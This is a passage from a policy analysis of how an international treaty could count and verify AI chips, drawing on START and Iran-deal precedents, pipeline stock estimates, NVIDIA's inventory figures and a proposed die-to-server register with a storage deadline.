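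Chips also become obsolete. START's parties could declare a type of missile "retired" and then report the number and location of those remaining every three months if they were mobile, or every six months if they were not. A treaty on AI chips could create a similar category for old chips, which would remain accountable but require fewer reports.

### When a broken chip stops counting

Scher and colleagues apply the same caution to scrap. Under Article V, paragraph 7 of their draft, broken, defective, surplus and decommissioned AI chips count as working until the technical body has arranged certification of their destruction. Owners may destroy chips only under oversight and by approved methods, and may not salvage or resell components without express permission.

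Under this rule, a state that falsely declares 10,000 working chips broken gains nothing, because they still count. The rule also deters a state from setting aside chips with minor faults and repairing them later. But it burdens honest owners. Under the draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, a repair shop with 17 dead H100s would have to be a declared facility.

The problem is larger in a factory. On the illustrative H100 wafer, 18 of the 63 dies fail the test. If a failed die is a "defective AI chip" and counts the same as a working H100, the rejects from one wafer exceed the threshold of 16. The annex that defines AI chips could exempt dies that have never worked, but inspectors would then need another way to confirm that the rejects had never worked. One option is to treat each wafer's rejects as a single item, keep them in a sealed container and destroy them together.

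START's parties set strict rules for scrapping missiles only where scrapping affected a limit. Mobile missiles stayed under the treaty until the owner had eliminated them by agreed procedures. The owner had to announce the elimination 30 days ahead and give each missile's identifier. Missiles for silos and submarines also stayed under the treaty until the owner made them unusable, but the owner could choose the method. *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis*, part of the American commentary, explains that the owner had this choice because START did not cap spare missiles of these kinds. If a chip treaty capped modules but not dies, its parties could similarly require witnessed destruction for modules and accept a report for dies, but they would then have no reliable count of the remaining dies.

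It can be hard to prove which chip was destroyed. Inspectors would normally read the chip's ID and match it to the register, then issue a certificate after watching the owner crush the chip. But a dead chip may not report its ID, which would leave inspectors relying on the label on the module's lid. An owner could then put the lid of a working module on a dead one, have the dead module destroyed and keep the working one. Inspectors could remove the lid and compare the dies with reference images, but this would establish only the type of chip. If they later found the working module, its chip ID would expose the fraud, because the register would list that chip as destroyed. The certificate should therefore show whether inspectors read the ID or relied on the label.

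The ban on salvage would also stop buyers from taking scarce memory out of modules that someone had declared broken. It would waste some good parts. The 11 failed modules in the Arizona example contain 88 stacks of memory, and most of them may still work, although stacks are hard to reuse once they have been soldered and sealed in place.

### Iran's rotor tubes and bellows

The closest precedent for counting components comes from the same 2015 agreement with Iran. A centrifuge spins uranium gas in a rotor made of thin-walled tubes. In longer rotors, flexible joints called bellows connect the tubes. Rotor tubes and bellows are hard to make and have few other uses, so a state with a hidden stock of them could assemble centrifuges quickly at a secret site.

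Iran agreed to give the agency an initial inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, and to report every change. Inspectors could count and number them, and track them with seals and cameras. These measures were to last 20 years. Iran also had to declare the machines it used to make the components and where they were, and let the agency monitor them continuously.

The inventory included tubes and bellows inside finished centrifuges as well as loose ones, so a tube stayed on the list when workers built it into a machine. A chip treaty could treat dies and memory stacks the same way, so packaging would change a component's recorded location without removing it from the count. The number of components per centrifuge varied by model, just as the number of dies per package varies by chip. By most published descriptions, Iran's first-generation IR-1 has four tubes and its IR-2m has two, so 100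 tubes could become 25 IR-1s or 50 IR-2ms.

The United States left the agreement in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the agreement's monitoring measures. Under a temporary arrangement, the agency's cameras kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and inspectors could not see them. That June, sabotage damaged a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge components. It destroyed one of the agency's four cameras there and badly damaged another, and inspectors never recovered the destroyed camera's recording. The agency installed new cameras in December, but it had no pictures of the workshop for the months between. In June 2022, Iran had 27 of the agency's cameras removed from its nuclear sites.

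The agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and could not restore it. For several more years, inspectors visited the declared enrichment plants under Iran's basic safeguards agreement and could count the centrifuges installed there, but they could not tell how many others Iran had made or where it kept them.

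A chip treaty could face the same situation if a party suspended inspections at its packaging plants but still admitted inspectors to its data centres. Chip IDs would let inspectors later sort the chips they found into those made before and after the gap. Production records that a foreign foundry had committed to in advance would also show the most dies the party could have obtained from it. Neither would reveal how many chips the party had made from its own dies and hidden. The parties could agree beforehand to assume that a plant had run at full capacity whenever inspectors were absent. After a gap of 26 weeks, a plant able to make 30,000 modules a week would add 780,000 to its owner's count, unless the owner could prove that it had made fewer.

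## What each starting point leaves uncounted, and rules that combine them

Even with full access for inspectors, a treaty leaves some finished silicon uncounted if it starts counting later than the die. The amount depends on how fast the plants work and how long each chip takes to reach the event that starts the count. On average,

stock = production rate × time in the pipeline.

Queueing researchers call this Little's law. It describes a steady flow, so it needs adjusting when production grows or an owner starts holding stock for longer.

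### An invented production line

All figures in this example are assumptions. A hypothetical state's plants complete 1,000,000 modules a year, or about 19,231 a week. Its dies spend four weeks in storage after they pass their test. Packaging and final test take six weeks, board and server assembly five, and delivery and installation eight.

If a module starts to count once it has passed its final test, its dies have already existed for ten weeks. At 19,231 modules a week, the uncounted silicon at any moment is enough for about 192,000 modules. If the count starts at the completed server, the delay is 15 weeks and the figure is 288,000; if it starts at installation, they are 23 weeks and 442,000. If each module contains two dies, the number of uncounted dies is twice the number of modules.

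Now suppose the owner keeps its dies for 26 weeks instead of four. If counting starts at the packaged module, the delay before silicon is counted rises from ten weeks to 32, and the uncounted silicon rises from enough for 192,000 modules to enough for about 615,000. The extra 423,000 modules' worth would also go uncounted under the two later starting points.

To build up this extra stock, the state could slow its packaging lines while its fabs kept working. Other states would then see fewer new modules than usual and might ask why. The state could instead raise die production and store the surplus, which would leave the number of new modules unchanged. Accumulating the extra stock this way would take more than four years if the state made 10% more dies than its packaging lines used, or 44 weeks if it made 50% more.

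Sources exist for some of the stage times. Epoch AI's model uses ten weeks from finished wafer to sale, with a range of eight to fourteen. That equals the ten weeks assumed here for storage, packaging and test, but Epoch's figure may also include some board assembly, since a chip may already be on a board when NVIDIA sells it. For the last stage, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports NVIDIA's statement that its largest cloud customers brought Vera Rubin systems into production in about one month, half the time the previous generation took. That suggests about four weeks for Rubin and nine for Blackwell. The five weeks for board and server assembly remain an assumption.

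| Count starts at | Invented times | Dies held for 26 weeks | Sourced times where available | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested die | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Packaged module | 192,000 | 615,000 | 192,000 | 154,000 to 269,000 |
| Completed server | 288,000 | 712,000 | 288,000 | 250,000 to 365,000 |
| Installation | 442,000 | 865,000 | 365,000 | 327,000 to 538,000 |

The fourth column uses ten weeks to a finished chip and four weeks for installation. The low end of the range uses eight weeks and four, and the high end uses fourteen and nine. The installation figures are probably too low for many operators, because NVIDIA was describing its most experienced customers and did not make clear when the month began. The month may leave out shipping and warehouse time.

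When production is growing, the pipeline holds more than the weekly installation rate multiplied by the pipeline's length in weeks. This is because the dies now in storage were made at a higher weekly rate than the dies in the servers now being installed, which were made months earlier. If production doubles every year and operators now install 19,231 modules a week, the 23-week pipeline holds enough silicon for about 518,000 modules, compared with 442,000 if production were constant. Such growth is realistic. NVIDIA reported that its revenue rose by 103% in the year to October 2026, though part of that may reflect higher prices.

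### The scale of real stocks

The invented line is smaller than several real ones. Epoch AI projected about 30,000 Trainium2 chips a week for Amazon, and its estimate for Google in early 2026 works out at about 34,000 a week. Packaging capacity gives a rough idea of world output. TSMC's target of 125,000 interposer wafers a month would yield about 433,000 large modules a week, at 15 per wafer. That is 4.3 million modules in ten weeks and almost 10 million in 23 weeks. TSMC's actual output is probably lower, because the target is for capacity, some wafers carry network chips, and some modules fail. But the figure also leaves out other packaging companies.

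Company accounts provide another check. NVIDIA's report for the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026 divides its inventory into raw materials, work in process and finished goods. Dividing the dollar value of each category by the company's weekly cost of sales converts it into weeks of inventory. NVIDIA had revenue of $96.2 billion and a gross margin of 75% that quarter, so its cost of sales was about $24 billion, or $1.85 billion a week.

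| NVIDIA's inventory | 25 January 2026 | 26 July 2026 | July stock in weeks of sales at cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | $11.3 billion | 6 |
| Work in process | $8.8 billion | $13.4 billion | 7 |
| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | $6.9 billion | 4 |
| Total | $21.4 billion | $31.6 billion | 17 |

Work in process and finished goods together equal about 11 weeks of sales, close to the ten weeks the invented line takes to make a tested module. The match suggests that the order of magnitude is right, but it is partly luck. Accountants value an unfinished chip at what the company has spent on it so far, and a die with no memory or package has cost much less than a finished module. If the company has spent, on average, half the final cost of each unfinished chip, the $13.4 billion represents 14 weeks of production rather than seven.

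The total has kept rising, from $25.8 billion in April, according to NVIDIA, to $39.7 billion in October, according to Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026), a summary of company filings prepared with AI. The October figure is 26% higher than July's, mostly because the business grew. At October's rate of sales, the stock would last just under 18 weeks, compared with 17 in July. Inspectors who tracked only the size of each company's stock would get false alarms about stockpiling whenever the industry grew, so they would also need to track how many weeks the stock would last.

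### What accounts leave out

A balance sheet doesn't show how many chips a company holds or where they are. NVIDIA's inventory also includes gaming and network products, so its dollar value doesn't reflect AI chips alone. The raw materials are especially hard to interpret. Their value tripled between January and July, probably in large part because of memory. In the following quarter, NVIDIA's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts, as Tom's Hardware reports. These commitments could give inspectors advance notice of future production, but most of the goods can't be counted yet because suppliers haven't made them.

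Chips could also lose almost all their book value and still be able to run AI systems. When a company expects to sell stock for less than it cost, or not at all, it records a provision that lowers the stock's book value. NVIDIA recorded provisions of $3.2 billion in the first half of its fiscal year 2026, when export restrictions left it with H20 chips it could not sell.

A sale also doesn't mean that anyone has installed the chip. After leaving NVIDIA's inventory, it may spend months with a distributor or server maker. The date of payment doesn't show when a chip was installed either, because NVIDIA gives some financially strong customers from 90 days to a year to pay while they build large data centres. The fall in NVIDIA's finished goods inventory from $8.8 billion to $6.9 billion is therefore hard to interpret. NVIDIA may have delivered products faster, sold chips that had been waiting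 for export approval, or reduced the book value of its inventory, and none of these would show that more chips were running.

Adding up different companies' accounts can also miss modules or count them twice, because the companies' quarters end on different dates. Amazon's ended on 30 June and NVIDIA's on 26 July. A module that NVIDIA delivered to Amazon on 10 July would be missing from both Amazon's June stock and NVIDIA's July stock. On the invented line, this 26-day gap would leave about 71,000 modules uncounted. Adding NVIDIA's July stock to Amazon's September stock would instead count a module delivered in August twice. A treaty could avoid both errors by requiring every company to report its stock as of the same date.

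### A steady pipeline or a stockpile

In a steady pipeline, a new die enters storage for each one that leaves, so the uncounted stock stays the same size and the parties can allow for it in the cap. Suppose they want the invented state to have at most 1,000,000 modules in total, but they start counting at installation. They could cap installed modules at 558,000, assuming that another 442,000 are in the pipeline. If the state then starts storing its dies for 26 weeks, its total rises to 1,423,000, but the number that counts doesn't change.

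How much a stockpile matters depends on how soon it could become working servers. The figures below are given first for the invented stage times, then with delivery and installation shortened from eight weeks to four.

| Form of the stock | Weeks until the first servers run | With faster installation |
|---|---|---|
| Tested dies | 19 | 15 |
| Packaged modules | 13 | 9 |
| Completed servers | 8 | 4 |

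These are commercial schedules, and a government in a hurry might move faster. A server stored beside a hall with power and cooling could be running within days. 100,000 uncounted servers are therefore more dangerous than 100,000 modules' worth of uncounted dies, even though the processors are the same. Comparing starting points by number alone does not show this difference. Counting at installation leaves the most silicon uncounted, and about 154,000 of the invented state's uncounted modules are in finished servers.

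The time until the last part of a stock enters service also depends on spare capacity:

time = stock ÷ spare weekly capacity + weeks for the remaining steps.

If the packaging lines are already fully occupied with new dies, the extra dies for 423,000 modules don't raise weekly output, although they would keep the lines running if the state lost its fabs. If the state has twice the packaging capacity it normally uses, the extra dies take 22 weeks to enter packaging and another 19 to become running servers, for a total of 41 weeks. If it has four times the capacity it normally uses, the total is about 26 weeks.

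For finished servers, electricity is likely to be the limit. Installing 423,000 modules would take about 5,900 GB300 racks. At 142 kilowatts each, the racks would draw some 830 megawatts at full load, not counting cooling. NVIDIA told investors that expanding energy capacity is a complex process that takes years. A state could build this capacity openly and call it preparation for ordinary growth, but other states would at least see the power lines and substations.

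Inspectors could therefore look at a stock of dies together with the capacity to package and install them. A company with many dies, no memory and fully booked packaging lines probably has a supply problem. A state with many dies, a matching stock of memory, idle packaging lines and powered but empty halls could be preparing to leave the treaty. The evidence would rarely be so clear, because companies also build up stocks and spare capacity before they launch a new product.

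The age of the dies would help to distinguish the two cases. On the invented line, no die should be older than about four weeks when it enters packaging. An owner who builds a stockpile either leaves some dies in storage, where they age, or uses the oldest first, so every die is old when it reaches packaging. The test dates in the plant's records would show either pattern.

### Declare at the die, count at the module, locate at the server

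A treaty can start different duties at different points. It could require the owner to declare a die when it passes its test, count the module toward the cap when it passes its final test, and record the server's location when an operator installs it. START did something similar for mobile missiles. It restricted their motors to certain places before they became part of a missile, and it set separate limits on spare missiles.

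| Stage | Event | What the owner reports | Effect on the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | It passes its test on the wafer | Chip ID, design and test date | None |
| Module | It passes its final test | Dies and memory inside, and measured speed | The module starts to count |
| Server | Someone first connects it to a site's power supply | Location and modules inside | None |

At any moment, the invented state would have declared enough dies for 192,000 modules, with enough for 77,000 in storage and enough for 115,000 in packaging. Another 250,000 modules would already count while in server factories, on trucks or awaiting installation. The parties would know about everything made after the die test.

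The arrangement disadvantages honest operators. A state at its cap would have to retire an old module each time a new one passed its final test, 13 weeks before the replacement was running. It would have 250,000 fewer modules in service than under a rule that counted at installation. The parties could raise the cap by that amount, but the state could then use the extra room for working modules whenever it had fewer modules between final test and installation.

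Article VI of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed plan for following chips through these stages. To prevent smuggling out of the monitored system, it would require monitoring from the fabrication of processor dies and HBM until the chips are in a monitored facility.

Under the notes on production monitoring, inspectors would also watch important supplies, such as the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Under the draft, parties can normally expect approval to sell chips to one another, but not to sell the equipment for making them. An AI chip is useful for a few years, whereas a plant can produce chips for much longer. If equipment sales were approved as readily as chip sales, a state could join the treaty, build up a chip industry with foreign equipment, and then withdraw.

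If Article VI worked as intended, all of the invented line's finished silicon would be observed. The article would not by itself limit how much of it a state could hold. The draft's council could cap yearly production, but a state's stock also depends on how long it stores what it makes. A state that obeyed a cap of 1,000,000 modules a year could still keep its dies for 26 weeks, and its stock would grow the longer it stored them. The parties would also need to limit storage time, or make long storage use up part of the state's allowance.

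### A deadline for stored dies

One way to do this would be to adapt START's 12-month deadline for silos. A die could count when its module passes the final test, or a set number of weeks after the die passes its own test, whichever comes first. None of the chip proposals considered so far contains such a deadline, so the details that follow are a suggestion.

A 12-week deadline limits the uncounted stock to 12 weeks of die production, or about 231,000 modules' worth for the invented state. If the state kept its dies for 26 weeks before packaging, about 385,000 modules' worth would pass the deadline and start to count, and the other 231,000 would remain uncounted. The deadline would change nothing in the ordinary case, where a die becomes a tested module in ten weeks.

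The parties would have to negotiate the number of weeks. At eight weeks, the deadline would come before most modules were finished, so the treaty would in practice count dies. At 12 weeks, an honest plant would have two weeks more than Epoch AI's central estimate of 10 weeks, but a plant at the slow end of Epoch AI's range, which takes 14 weeks, would often miss the deadline. At 16 weeks, the slower plant would have enough time, but up to 308,000 modules' worth could go uncounted. Each additional week would let a state that wants to build up a stock keep another 19,231 modules' worth uncounted.

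An owner could try to keep the clock from starting by leaving its wafers untested. To prevent this, the clock could start at the test or four weeks after the wafer leaves its last process step, whichever is earlier. If a wafer was still untested at the deadline, all its candidate dies would count. On the illustrative H100 wafer, that means 63 dies instead of the 45 that would have passed, which gives the owner a good reason to test. The separate deadline that runs from the start of work on the wafer would need to cover an owner who stopped before the last step. The clock must also run from the *first* test, or an owner could restart it by testing the same dies again.

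A loose die has to count as some fraction of a module. The parties could take the most powerful module that uses the die's design and divide that module's computing power by the number of dies in it. A die for a two-die module would then count as half a module.

This deadline has the same drawback as one for boards or servers. The parties would need a reliable record from the plant, and if they had one for every tested die, they could count dies from the start. But the deadline still has practical advantages. On most lines, nearly every die would enter the count as part of a module whose speed and memory inspectors could measure, and the parties would have to assume a value only for the rest. They also wouldn't have to deduct dies that failed in packaging before the deadline.

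Companies that hold dies for innocent reasons would dislike the deadline. Huawei's dies would have started to count while the company was still looking for memory to package with them. A state below its cap would lose nothing, but a state at its cap would have to retire working modules to make room for dies it could not use. The parties could let each state keep a small, fixed number of older dies under seal without counting them, much as START let silo bases keep a few spare missiles. Exempting all sealed dies would defeat the deadline's purpose, since a state that expelled the inspectors could break the seals the same day.

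### Counting each chip once

Under a combined rule, the same silicon appears in the records as a die, then as part of a module, then as part of a server. The parties must make sure it adds to the total only once.

Suppose 1,000 dies pass their test on 1 March, and the design uses two dies per module. By 10 May, the plant has made 800 of them into 400 working modules, which count from the day they pass their final test. The 12-week deadline falls on 24 May, and the remaining 200 dies start to count as 100 modules, bringing the total to 500. In July, the plant packages those 200 dies too. The entry for each new module must replace the entries for the two dies inside it. Otherwise the total would rise to 600, although the state has made only enough dies for 500. If two of the new modules fail their final test, they stay in the total until inspectors certify their destruction, because their dies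 already count.

The general rule is to count only items that are not inside another item on the register, and to count each as the number of modules it contains. A Blackwell rack would have 217 entries: 144 for dies, 72 for modules and one for the rack itself. Only the rack would count toward the total, as 72 modules. If a technician removes a module, the rack counts as 71 and the loose module as one. A die that someone recovers from a module would also have to return to the register as a separate item.

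The links between entries also let inspectors detect false reports. If they read a chip ID in a working server and the register lists that die as in storage, the owner has either made a mistake or filed a false report. A few such cases might be clerical errors, but several hundred from the same warehouse would be a reason to open every carrier in it.

Two states could also both count the same shipment, or both omit it. To prevent this, the register would transfer responsibility from one state to the other in a single step when the receiver signed for the chips.

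### Cost, secrecy and foreign plants

The register would be cheap. The invented state would add about two million entries for dies, one million for modules and 14,000 for racks each year, which is a small database by commercial standards. Checking the entries in data centres and warehouses would not require an enormous staff either. If 10,000 of the state's 1,000,000 modules were missing from their registered locations, inspectors who checked about 230 modules at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing, according to the formula Baker gives for random checks. Inspectors would need free access to every declared site, and the owner would have to be unable to move modules ahead of them.

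Such checks can find declared chips that are missing but not chips that nobody declared. To find those, the parties would have to inspect fabs and packaging plants, which would probably account for most of the expense. A treaty that counted only modules could do without inspectors at fabs, but it would then have no test dates from which to set a deadline. A cheaper compromise would set the deadline from the date the packaging plant received the dies. This would limit the stock at the packaging plant, but the fab could still hold dies indefinitely.

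Declaring every good die would reveal a plant's yield to anyone who also knew how many wafers it had processed. The 12-week deadline would reduce this problem. The plant could keep its list of tested dies private and publish only a cryptographic commitment to it, then reveal the entries for dies that had not become modules within 12 weeks. The rest would appear in the register as they came out of packaging. Since the plant could still leave dies off the list from the start, inspectors would have to check some wafers against it.

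Server locations are sensitive for a different reason. A complete list would reveal each cloud company's capacity to its competitors and each state's most valuable data centres to rival armed forces. The parties already know where the largest sites are, so the list would mainly add detail about smaller ones. They could allow only the inspecting body to see it, but the two most powerful parties would probably insist on seeing the data themselves. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to want independent means of verification.

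If the invented line's fabs and packaging plants were in a place outside the treaty, its unfinished stock, enough for 192,000 modules, would be abroad, and imported modules and servers could count only on arrival. An imported die would keep its 12 weeks only if the foreign plant supplied a test date that inspectors could verify. Otherwise it would count at once, which would give buyers a reason to demand good records from their suppliers.

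An owner could still leave its dies abroad for as long as it wished. The parties could require their companies to declare inventory they own in foreign plants, which NVIDIA already includes in its published accounts. This requirement would be harder to apply to Google and Amazon, because the manufacturers own much of the unfinished inventory made for them. The treaty would therefore have to cover dies that a company had ordered as well as those it owned.

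The dies that Huawei reportedly obtained from TSMC show what a deadline could add if the foreign plant cooperated. By the highest estimates, TSMC's records would have listed about 2.9 million dies for Sophgo, enough for 1.45 million of Huawei's two-die chips. After 12 weeks, the register would have shown most of those dies as tested but not packaged. Inspectors could then have asked Sophgo where they were, without knowing that Huawei was involved. Sophgo might have answered with false packaging reports, but it would then have had to show inspectors the modules.
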